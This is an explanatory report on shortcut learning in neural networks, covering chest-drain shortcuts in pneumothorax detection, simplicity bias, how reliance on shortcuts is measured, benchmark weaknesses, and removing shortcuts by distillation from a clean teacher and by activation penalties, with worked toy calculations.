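# Removing shortcut learning from neural networks: distillation from a clean teacher and penalties on internal activations

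## What is a shortcut, and why does ordinary training learn it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but is irrelevant to the task. The network then does well on data that resemble the training set and badly on data where the feature no longer predicts the answer. For example, a network meant to recognise cows can learn to detect grass, because most photographs of cows show a pasture, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's known failures are symptoms of this one problem.

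The grass is a *shortcut feature*, and its correlation with the label "cow" is *spurious*. The animal's shape is a *core feature* because it is relevant to the task and still predicts the label when the scenery changes. Researchers have proposed many ways to make a network ignore shortcut features and use core features. Two of them, distillation from a clean teacher and penalties on internal activations, change what happens inside the network during training.

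### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal, and radiologists usually find it on a chest X-ray. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on X-rays taken while it is in place. Public X-ray collections contain many images taken after a drain was fitted, so in these collections a drain is a very good predictor of the label "pneumothorax". However, it is useless for diagnosis, because doctors fit it only after diagnosing the condition.

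Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured this effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They had a radiologist review the mistakes of an existing model for CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Many of the pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) that the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The team scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because most of the pneumothorax cases had already been treated, the overall figure hides the model's worse performance on untreated patients, who are the ones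 in danger.

A gap like that could arise without a shortcut if patients with drains have larger collapses, which are easier to see. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, trained their own network on the same collection and got almost the same gap, 0.94 against 0.74, but larger collapses could explain that result too.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) gives much stronger evidence. Kina and Petersen trained a network on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease agree and 0.226 on those where they conflict. A score that far below 0.5 means the network mostly ranked patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, which larger collapses cannot explain. The test set held only 100 images, but the result barely changed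 across ten training runs. Kina and Petersen also note that large pre-trained image models do not solve the problem. If a drain is recognisable in the image and correlates with the label, nothing stops a classifier built on such a model from using it.

How strongly the shortcut goes with the label in the training data is its *prevalence*. At 100% the shortcut predicts the label perfectly, and the training set contains no counterexample at all. (In medicine the same word means how common a disease is, which is a different thing.)

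### What ordinary training does

A neural network is a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it, using adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and the last produces a score for each possible label. The numbers the layers in between produce are the network's *activations*. *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) describes the network as a feature extractor, which turns the input into activations, followed by a final linear layer, which turns those activations into scores.

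The split is useful because a network can rely on a shortcut at the output and still represent the core feature internally. Kina and Petersen rescaled the scores of their chest-drain network separately for patients with and without a drain, without changing the network itself. The AUC on the conflicting images rose from 0.23 to 0.73. So the network had already detected signs of the disease, but the drain had a stronger effect on its scores.

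Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. If the label *y* is +1 or −1 and the network's score is *f*, a common choice is the log-loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−*y·f*))

The loss is close to zero when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude, and it grows when the sign is wrong. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many thousands of times. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), reduces only the average loss over the training data and doesn't take into account whether a feature makes medical sense.

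To discourage some behaviour, one can add a *penalty* that grows with it:

total loss = average loss + λ × penalty

When the weight λ is zero, the penalty has no effect. As λ grows, training reduces the penalty further but loses more accuracy on the training labels. Kina and Petersen tried a penalty that measures how far the average score for patients with a drain differs from the average for patients without one, calculated separately for the sick and the healthy.

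### Two features, one of them wrong

A toy example lets us calculate how strongly training favors the shortcut. Let the label *y*, a core feature *c* and a shortcut *s* each be +1 or −1, with both labels equally common. In the training data, *c* agrees with the label 90% of the time and *s* always does, so the shortcut's prevalence is 100%. In later data, *s* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the label, while *c* still agrees with the label 90% of the time.

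| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy once *s* is random |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only *s* | 100% | 50% |
| Reads only *c* | 90% | 90% |

Anyone who could see both columns would choose the second model. Ordinary training has access only to the first column.

The simplest possible network has the score *f* = *w_c·c* + *w_s·s*, with both weights starting at zero. A model that uses *c* alone can reduce its average log-loss to about 0.33, at a weight of about 2.2. Any larger weight raises the total loss on the 10% of examples where *c* is wrong by more than it lowers the total loss on the rest. If a model uses *s* alone, its loss falls towards zero as the weight grows, because *s* is never wrong in training.

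At the start of training, the gradient increases *w_s* at a rate of 0.5 and *w_c* at 0.4, and *w_s* stays larger from then on. After a single step, the model follows *s* wherever the two features disagree. With further training, *w_c* levels off near 1.1 while *w_s* keeps growing. The trained model gives some weight to the core feature, but never enough to change a prediction, so its accuracy is 50% once *s* is random.

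Lowering the prevalence helps only once *s* becomes less reliable than *c*. Suppose *c* is right in 90% of training examples, and *s* is sometimes wrong too, independently of *c*. When the two features disagree, the most accurate way to combine them is to follow *s* if the prevalence is above 90% and *c* if it is below.

### Simplicity bias

Real networks do not switch at the point given by that arithmetic, because they tend to learn whatever is simple to compute (*simplicity bias*), and shortcuts are often simpler than core features. For example, a drain is a bright tube with sharp edges, while a small pneumothorax can be hard even for a radiologist to see.

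The clearest evidence comes from data in which the core feature and the shortcut both predict the label perfectly, so a network can reach full accuracy using either one. Murali and colleagues trained a standard image network on pairs of stacked pictures, with the core feature below and the shortcut above, then tested it with the upper picture blanked out. When the lower picture was a coat or a dress and the upper one an easy handwritten digit, accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing. With a harder upper picture, an aeroplane or a car, accuracy stayed at 99%. The shortcut was equally predictive in both cases, but it reduced accuracy only when it was easier than the core feature. The team measured difficulty by how many layers the network needed before its classification settled.

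In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be. They trained four kinds of image network on handwritten digits paired with photographs of cars and trucks. All four relied on the digits alone. Swapping the photographs at random didn't change their predictions, although one of the same networks could reach 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use. In a second, synthetic dataset, the simple feature was only 95% predictive and the complex ones were perfectly predictive. The networks still used the simple feature, which limited them to about 95% accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

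Shah and colleagues built these datasets to bring out the effect, and found that neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial examples removed it. The effect may not be a fixed property of networks, though. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies an approach based on spectral dynamics to the digits and photographs, and reports networks that do use the photographs.

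*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes the idea of a "simple" feature more precise by separating *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's experiments, the core feature was right 90% of the time, as in the toy example, and the shortcut was less reliable but more available. Networks preferred the shortcut when it was sufficiently more available. A difference in size alone could be enough. When the shortcut was an object that covered more of the image than the core object, a standard network tended to favour it even though it was the worse predictor. This may be partly why backgrounds are such effective shortcuts. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more depth made it worse.

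The loss and the gradient steps are part of the cause. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on a core feature that always predicted the label, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but ten times larger in scale, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong.

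Gradient descent on the log-loss tends towards solutions with small weights. A large-scale shortcut needs only a small weight to classify nine in ten examples correctly, and the model can memorise the remaining tenth from the noise. Classifying every example with the core feature would take larger weights. This finding is more troubling than the toy example because the model relied on the shortcut even though the core feature was the better predictor on the training data.

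More data should sometimes stop a network from relying on a shortcut, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts when. It treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to account for its prediction errors, which grows with every example. A simple, slightly inaccurate shortcut gives the shorter description when there are few examples, but its errors add up as the dataset grows, until a more complex core feature gives a shorter one. On a coloured-digit task, the sample sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted ones.

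But the argument works only if the core feature predicts better than the shortcut. At 100% prevalence, the shortcut makes no errors that could add up, so more data of the same kind will not stop the network from using it. Marty and colleagues also found the reverse case, in which extra data shifted networks from a reliable core feature to complex cues that were more predictive in training but specific to the data's source.

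### Why a remedy needs outside information

Nothing in the toy training set marks *s* as the wrong feature. If we swapped the names of *c* and *s*, the same rows would describe a task in which the perfect predictor is the legitimate feature and the 90% predictor is a distraction. Telling the two tasks apart requires knowing what the columns stand for, which an algorithm cannot learn from the inputs and labels alone.

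Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *ZIN*. They illustrate it with images of digits in which shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. In one version of the task, shape is the core feature and colour the shortcut. In the other, the roles are reversed, but the pooled training data follow the same distribution. They then tested a method that tries to identify the spurious feature without being told what it is. It scored 67% on the first version and 18% on the second, because its built-in assumption about what shortcuts look like was correct only for the first. Ordinary training scored 14% and 80%. A method that also received information on which examples came from which source did well on both, scoring 66% and 85%.

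*FiLoRA* (2026) found that core features alone and spurious features alone separate the classes almost equally well, so measuring class separation gives little help in telling them apart.

So every remedy needs either outside knowledge or an assumption that may be false. The two remedies in this report differ in the form this knowledge takes.

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate a *clean teacher* that never learned the shortcut. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), the teacher learns from a small, hand-picked set of images without the bias. The student learns from the large, biased set while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. This method requires someone to assemble the clean set, but it doesn't require labels for the shortcut in the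 large one.

An activation penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the activations carrying the shortcut. It doesn't require clean images, but it does require the location of the shortcut. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) get this location from annotations of the spurious signal in the training images. Annotating by hand is expensive, so they also tested annotations generated by pre-trained models and report that these work well as a substitute.

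## How can one tell whether a network still relies on a shortcut?

A shortcut still works on test data from the same source as the training data, so a tester has to change how the shortcut relates to the label and see whether the predictions get worse. Testers can do this in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

### One network, three test sets

Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, a classifier does not rely on a shortcut if its output for an image stays the same when the shortcut is changed to one that goes with a different label. To check this, they make three versions of each test set. In the *contaminated* version, the shortcut is tied to the label as in training. In the *permuted* version, it is no longer tied to the label, and in the *clean* version, it is absent.

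The simplest case uses MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Each training image has a 4×4-pixel patch added to a random corner. The patch is white for a zero and gets darker by a fixed amount with each higher digit, so its brightness indicates the label. In the permuted test set, the patches are assigned at random.

The table compares untreated networks with networks of the same design trained on clean data. It also includes two cases from a set of children's chest X-rays, where the network must detect pneumonia. Their score is the F-score, which combines the share of sick patients the network finds with the share of its pneumonia diagnoses that are correct (1 is perfect).

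| Task and training | Contaminated | Permuted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on clean data | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Digits, untreated | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.627 |
| Pneumonia with text tags, trained on clean data | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.949 |
| Pneumonia with text tags, untreated | 0.994 | 0.426 | 0.902 |
| Pneumonia with stripes, trained on clean data | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| Pneumonia with stripes, gradient penalty | 0.510 | 0.523 | 0.528 |

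On the contaminated digits, the untreated network gets 99.5% right and beats the network trained on clean data, so anyone who had only this test set would choose the wrong network. On the permuted digits, the untreated network's accuracy falls by 17.6 points, while the accuracy of the network trained on clean data falls by 0.1.

That drop slightly understates the effect, because with ten digits and random patches, about one image in ten keeps the right patch by chance. If the network does as well on those images as on the contaminated set, its accuracy on the rest is about 80%. The network therefore relies only partly on the patch, since it usually recognises the digit even when the patch matches a different one.

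Accuracy is lowest on the clean digits, at 62.7%, even though they contain no misleading patch. This is probably because every training image had a patch, so images without one are unlike those the network was trained on.

The X-rays with text tags show the reverse pattern. In training, every healthy patient's image carried the letters "ABC" and every pneumonia patient's image carried "XYZ". Without the letters, the untreated network scores 0.902, not far below the 0.949 of the network trained on clean data, so a tester who used only clean images might conclude that it had learned the task fairly well. With the letters swapped, its score falls to an average of 0.426 over five training runs. The runs differ widely (the standard deviation is 0.287), but in at least some of them the network clearly relies on the tag more than on the lungs.

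Swapping the tags is also a harsher test than assigning them at random, as was done for the digits. With only two labels, random tags would still be right half the time, while swapped tags are always wrong. Drops measured by the two tests are therefore not comparable.

The last row shows why the drop alone is not enough. This network was trained with a penalty on its *input gradients*, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Its score doesn't drop on the permuted set, but it is only about 0.5 on all three sets, compared with 0.94 for the network trained on clean data. A network that gave every patient the same diagnosis would also show no drop. Zhang and colleagues therefore report both the score on contaminated data and the change in it.

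### Comparing groups of cases

A natural shortcut such as a chest drain is hard to swap, unlike a text tag, so testers usually group existing examples by label and by whether the shortcut is present.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) used it to study networks that classify birds by their backgrounds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Ordinary training can produce a network with 97.3% average accuracy on their bird images but only 72.6% on waterbirds shown against a land background. The average is still high because such images are rare.

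This measure requires a shortcut label for every test example, so it covers only labelled shortcuts. Data can contain several shortcuts, and suppressing one may increase reliance on another. A low score may reflect reliance on the shortcut, but the worst group may also contain harder examples, or so few examples that a handful of errors decides the result.

A second measure is the *spurious gap*, used in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025). It is accuracy on *in-domain* data, which resemble the training set, minus accuracy on *out-of-domain* data, where the shortcut fails. The out-of-domain data for text are a separate set of specially written hard examples, while for images they are the group with the lowest accuracy in the ordinary test set. The text and image gaps are therefore different quantities, and the text gap also includes any extra difficulty of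 the hard examples.

The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can shrink without any gain in robustness. Cheng and colleagues found smaller gaps in networks trained without a teacher than in those trained with one, mainly because their in-domain accuracy was lower. Their out-of-domain accuracy was almost the same. The gap is therefore hard to interpret unless both accuracies are reported.

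For medical images, Boland and colleagues compare the network's *true positive rate*, the share of sick patients it identifies as sick, between cases that follow the training correlation and cases that oppose it. If the shortcut is a chest drain, the comparison is between sick patients with a drain and sick patients without one. A difference of 0 means the network identifies both groups equally often, and a difference of 1 means it identifies everyone in the first group and no one in the second. With artificial shortcuts at 100% prevalence, ordinary training on chest X-rays gave differences between 0.991 and 1.

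This measure suits diagnosis because a missed disease is usually the most dangerous error. But it leaves out healthy patients, so it can't detect a shortcut that mainly causes false alarms. It also depends on the cut-off for a positive diagnosis (0.5 in these experiments), and a network that classified every patient as sick would get a perfect score of 0.

A treated network's difference should be compared with that of a network trained on clean data, as well as with zero, because an artificial shortcut can produce a difference even in a network that could not have learned it. When the shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, networks trained on clean data still showed differences of 0.131 on chest X-rays and 0.409 on images of skin lesions. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroys fine texture that the networks need.

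### Data from another institution

All the measures so far require the tester to know what the shortcut is. Testing on another hospital's data can be done without knowing this, but it detects a shortcut only if the relation between shortcut and label is different there.

Testing a network on data from another institution can miss its reliance on a shortcut. Boland and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays in which a small, randomly placed square indicated the diagnosis. On test images with squares spread equally over sick and healthy patients, its AUC was 0.554, close to guessing, against 0.752 for a network trained on clean data. On X-rays from a different institution, the two networks scored 0.688 and 0.737. The gap was smaller there because those images contain no squares.

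A large drop in performance on new data can also be misleading. The network trained on clean images of skin lesions, with no artificial shortcut added, had an AUC of 0.811 on its own test set and 0.677 on a second collection. The second collection may contain different patients, cameras and diseases, and the original images may have had natural shortcuts. The drop alone does not show which of these caused it.

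### The standard benchmarks

Most research on shortcuts uses a few public datasets with known groups. Three of them come up throughout this literature:

- **Waterbirds** consists of artificial images. Its makers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training most birds appear on the matching background. Bird type and background together give four groups.
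- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and the shortcut is a label for gender. Hair colour and gender again give four groups, of which blond men are the rare one.
- **MNLI** (also called MultiNLI) consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its shortcuts include negation words, which often go with contradiction, and shared words, which often go with implication.

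McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS, a separate challenge set for MNLI, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It targets three rules of thumb that often work in MNLI. The first is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "the cat chased the dog" doesn't imply "the dog chased the cat". The second is that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, but "the dog by the cat slept" doesn't imply "the cat slept". The third is that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it, but "if the train is late, Anna will walk" doesn't imply that the train is late. BERT, then a leading language model, did very poorly on HANS after training on MNLI, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that it had adopted these rules.

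These benchmarks often rank remedies in different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that in published results, methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

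To find out why, they set three conditions for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And benchmarks with a similar difficulty due to the shortcut should rank methods similarly. They measure that difficulty with a statistic, *K*:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ]

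The reweighted model is trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. If reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, *K* is high and the shortcut was a large part of the problem. If it makes no difference, *K* is near zero and the group is hard for some other reason.

CelebA had a *K* of 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32, but NICO++ had −0.47. So NICO++ mostly measures something other than shortcuts, which helps explain why its ranking is so different. The version of MNLI with groups also had a *K* slightly below zero and failed the third condition. Bell and colleagues note that MNLI's creators never meant it for this purpose. They did not test HANS, so their result does not apply to it.

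One recommendation is for practitioners to calculate *K* for their own data and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This gave the best worst-group accuracy, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. Compared with choosing the method with the best overall average, it raised accuracy by at most a little over two points, and on one dataset it lowered accuracy by more than three. Calculating *K* also requires group labels. This recommendation has less support than the negative finding that success on one benchmark is weak evidence that a remedy will work on a different kind of shortcut.

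Bell and colleagues also argue that researchers should not use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender label reinforces views that could harm people who fit neither category.

Researchers have nevertheless kept using these datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests on datasets including Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, with worst-group accuracy as the main measure. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of skin-lesion images in which the shortcuts come from how the images were taken.

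*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) modifies old benchmarks to expose their weaknesses. It changes the make-up within the rare group, for example by altering which bird species it contains. One method that did slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data dropped by about 34.7% after such a change. Good worst-group accuracy can therefore depend on which examples happen to be in the group.

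Mislabelled images are another weakness. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that Waterbirds contains some, and adds a test in which up to 60% of the labels in the rare groups are wrong. Such errors are a problem for any method that gives rare examples more weight, because the mislabelled ones get more weight too.

### Tuning on data that a practitioner may not have

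Most remedies have settings to choose, such as the weight λ of a penalty. Researchers usually train with several values and keep the one that does best on *validation data*, examples held out from training. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this procedure favours a network that relies on the shortcut, because a remedy's benefit doesn't show on such data but any loss of accuracy does. In the digit example, the untreated network would score 99.5% on contaminated validation data, above even the 98.8% of a network that had never been trained on a patch.

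Researchers avoid this by using validation data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Zhang and colleagues tried penalty weights from a billionth to 1 and kept the one with the lowest loss on permuted validation images. Practitioners can't simply copy a published weight, because the best value can vary widely between networks. For the activation penalty on the X-rays with text tags, it was 0.001 for one standard network and 0.0000001 for another, a ten-thousandfold difference.

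In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) pasted handwritten digits onto photographs of birds, with each digit tied to a species in training. They chose the weight of the distillation loss using validation photographs with random digits. They call this an "oracle" criterion and note that every method in their comparison benefits from it. That makes the comparison fairer, but the scores may be higher than a user without such data could expect.

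The same problem affects methods that seem to need no shortcut labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. Several well-known methods that train without group labels, including Just Train Twice, still use them in validation.

Boland and colleagues avoid part of the problem by setting all their loss weights to 1. However, they stop training when the validation loss no longer improves, and in most of their experiments the validation data have the shortcut balanced across the labels. One experiment, on artificial brain scans, did without this advantage: the training, validation and test data all had the shortcut at 65% prevalence. The student still had a significantly smaller difference in true positive rate than a network trained in the ordinary way. This is encouraging, but 65%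 is a weak correlation, and the result may not hold for a shortcut that nearly always predicts the label.

A few counterexamples may not be enough to tell whether a network still relies on a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared correction methods using validation sets with only two examples from each rare group. Some methods did better with inferred group labels than with the true ones. The study attributes such fluctuations to the tiny validation groups, which make model selection unreliable.

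Two test examples from a rare group are too few to compare networks reliably. Suppose one network is right on 80% of the group and another on 60%, and their errors are independent. On two examples, the better network scores higher only 46% of the time. The two tie 39% of the time, and the worse network scores higher the remaining 15%.

Someone who has collected clean data for a teacher could hold some back for validation, but the untreated pneumonia network would have looked fairly good on clean images alone. Making a permuted set from those images requires knowing the shortcut and being able to insert it.

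### Heatmaps and probes

A *heatmap* marks the pixels that most affect a network's output. If a heatmap of a chest X-ray highlights the drain, it seems to show the shortcut directly, with no special test data. Heatmaps have exposed real shortcuts this way, but it is less clear whether they help someone who doesn't already know what to look for.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much networks relied on shortcuts that the researchers had planted. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same label. To confirm that a network used it, they took images without the shortcut that the network had assigned to other labels, and then added the shortcut. The *spurious score* is the share of these images for which the prediction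 changed to the shortcut's label. They classed networks with a score above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut and those with a score below 0.1 as normal.

They then examined three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a named concept affects the output, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Heatmaps could pick out a visible tag when the tester knew about it and used images that contained it. Even under those conditions, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blur.

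Heatmaps also raised false alarms. A test on recognising dog breeds compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The simplest type of heatmap scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a normal network, so a bright spot on the tag did not distinguish the two.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network for use. When participants did not know about the possible shortcuts, no type of explanation led them to clearly reject the networks that relied on one. When they did know, only those shown concept scores rejected these networks, with a median rating of 2. The median was 4 for people who saw only the predictions.

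*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation, based on how explanations differ between networks with and without the shortcut. The score could show that an explanation contains useful information. But a practitioner usually has only one network and no shortcut-free version to compare it with, which is closer to the situation of Adebayo and colleagues' participants.

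Heatmaps are more useful for checking a known shortcut. Chormai and colleagues replaced the pasted digit in each bird photograph with a different digit and measured how much the network's score changed. They also blanked out other parts of the image and measured the change. Replacing the digit tests its effect directly, so it gives stronger evidence than a bright spot on a heatmap. Heatmaps based on input gradients can also miss a shortcut that has vanished from the gradients but persists in the activations.

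A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those activations. If it can predict from them whether a shortcut is present, the network represents the shortcut. This does not prove that the network's output depends on the shortcut. The chest-drain network, for example, represented signs of disease that had little effect on its scores. A probe's failure is also limited evidence, because a more complex classifier might have succeeded. Bell and colleagues used a linear probe for a benchmark of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. It could not tell the continents apart better than chance, which they took as a sign that geography was not a usable shortcut.

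Boland and colleagues trained their probes to predict the disease instead of the shortcut. They measured confidence at each layer by how far the probe's output was from 0.5, which represents complete uncertainty. The probes were more confident on networks trained with a shortcut than on a network trained on clean data. With the noise shortcut, the difference was extreme in the earliest layers, while with the squares it became large only in later ones. This suggests where in the network a shortcut takes effect, but high confidence alone doesn't show that a network relies on one, because an easy core feature would also produce it.

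## How can a clean teacher steer a student away from a shortcut, and when can it not?

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Removing a shortcut uses the same procedure, but here the teacher is useful because it ignores the shortcut, and it can even be smaller than the student.

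### What soft probabilities add to a label

Output distillation trains the student on a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = (1 − *a*) × cross-entropy(label, student) + *a* × divergence(teacher, student)

The cross-entropy is the log-loss of ordinary training, extended to any number of labels. It equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the correct label. The divergence compares the two networks' probabilities over all the labels:

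divergence = Σ *t_k* log(*t_k* / *p_k*)

Here *t_k* and *p_k* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for label *k*. The sum is zero if the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. Setting *a* = 0 gives ordinary training, while *a* = 1 trains the student only to match the teacher, without using the labels.

A label names one class, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate how close an image is to the other classes. For example, two handwritten 2s have the same label, but if one looks slightly like a 3 and the other slightly like a 7, the teacher gives them different probabilities.

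In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, this extra information cut a small network's test errors from 146 with ordinary training to 74 with distillation. The large network that taught it made 67. When they then removed every 3 from the student's training images, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had corrected its general tendency to answer "3" too rarely. So a teacher's outputs can sometimes make up for cases missing from the student's data.

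A confident teacher gives some wrong labels tiny probabilities, such as one in a million, which barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's and student's scores by a *temperature*, *T*, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so differences between unlikely labels affect the loss more. They also multiply the loss term for matching the teacher by *T*², because a higher temperature would otherwise shrink its gradient.

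### The two-feature example with a teacher

In the earlier toy example, the core feature *c* agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, and the shortcut *s* agrees in all of them. We now add a clean teacher that uses only *c* and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label *c* indicates.

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, point out that distillation at temperature 1 is equivalent to ordinary training with a blended target:

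target = (1 − *a*) × label + *a* × teacher's probabilities

Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target, so the target tells us what the best student does. In the 10% of training examples where *c* and *s* conflict, *s* agrees with the label. The label therefore gives a probability of 1 to what *s* indicates, and the teacher gives it 0.1. The student's best probability for it is:

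(1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9*a*

The student follows the core feature only if this is below one half, which requires *a* to be above 5/9, or about 0.56. The simple network with score *w_c·c* + *w_s·s* can produce these probabilities exactly, so we can also calculate its weights.

| Weight *a* on the teacher | Probability for the label *s* indicates, in a conflict | *w_c* | *w_s* | Accuracy once *s* is random |
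|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1.1 | grows without limit | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.88 | 0.43 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

Accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% as *a* passes 5/9, but the reliance on *s* fades gradually. At *a* = 0.6, the student assigns 94% probability to the label *c* indicates when *s* agrees and 54% when it doesn't. Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, which requires the same output whatever the shortcut's value, this student still relies on *s*, and the reliance disappears only at *a* = 1.

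A less confident teacher needs more weight. If it gives the core feature's label a probability of *q*, then *a* must exceed 1/(2*q*), so even a completely certain teacher needs more than half the weight. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the labels than on the teacher, although they were not trying to remove a shortcut.

### When the shortcut and the core feature never conflict

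Raising *a* works in this example because *c* and *s* sometimes conflict, and when they do, the teacher's predictions follow *c*. If we delete the 10% of training examples where they conflict, the two features become identical throughout the student's data.

The teacher still gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. A student that uses only *c* can match this with a weight of 2.2, and so can a student that uses only *s*. Any pair of weights on *c* and *s* that adds up to 2.2 also matches the teacher perfectly. Because the divergence is zero for all of these students, matching outputs cannot favor the one that has learned the task over the one that has learned only the shortcut. More images of the same kind or a more accurate teacher will not help.

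The student's behavior then depends on which of the equally good solutions training reaches. If both weights start at zero and both features have the same scale, the weights grow equally and stop at 1.1 each. When *c* and *s* conflict, their contributions cancel, and the student gives each label a probability of 50%. Now suppose the shortcut is twice as large, entering the network as +2 or −2. Its weight grows twice as fast, and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so the shortcut contributes 1.76 of the total score of 2.2 and the core feature contributes 0.44. When the two conflict, this student gives the shortcut's label a probability of 79%, even though it matched a clean teacher perfectly in training.

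Distillation may even strengthen this preference for dominant features. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proves, for linear regression with early stopping, that distillation exaggerates gradient descent's tendency to first learn the directions in which the data vary most. A large, obvious shortcut is likely to lie along such a direction, although the proof does not address shortcuts.

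*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Wu, Lubana and colleagues, reports an early test of a similar situation with a harder task. They trained students only on a teacher's outputs. The inputs were strings of bits. Some bits selected one of several substrings, and the label was whether that substring contained an odd or even number of ones. A few other bits formed an easy cue, whose parity matched the label in a chosen share of the student's examples. The teacher had learned only the substring task.

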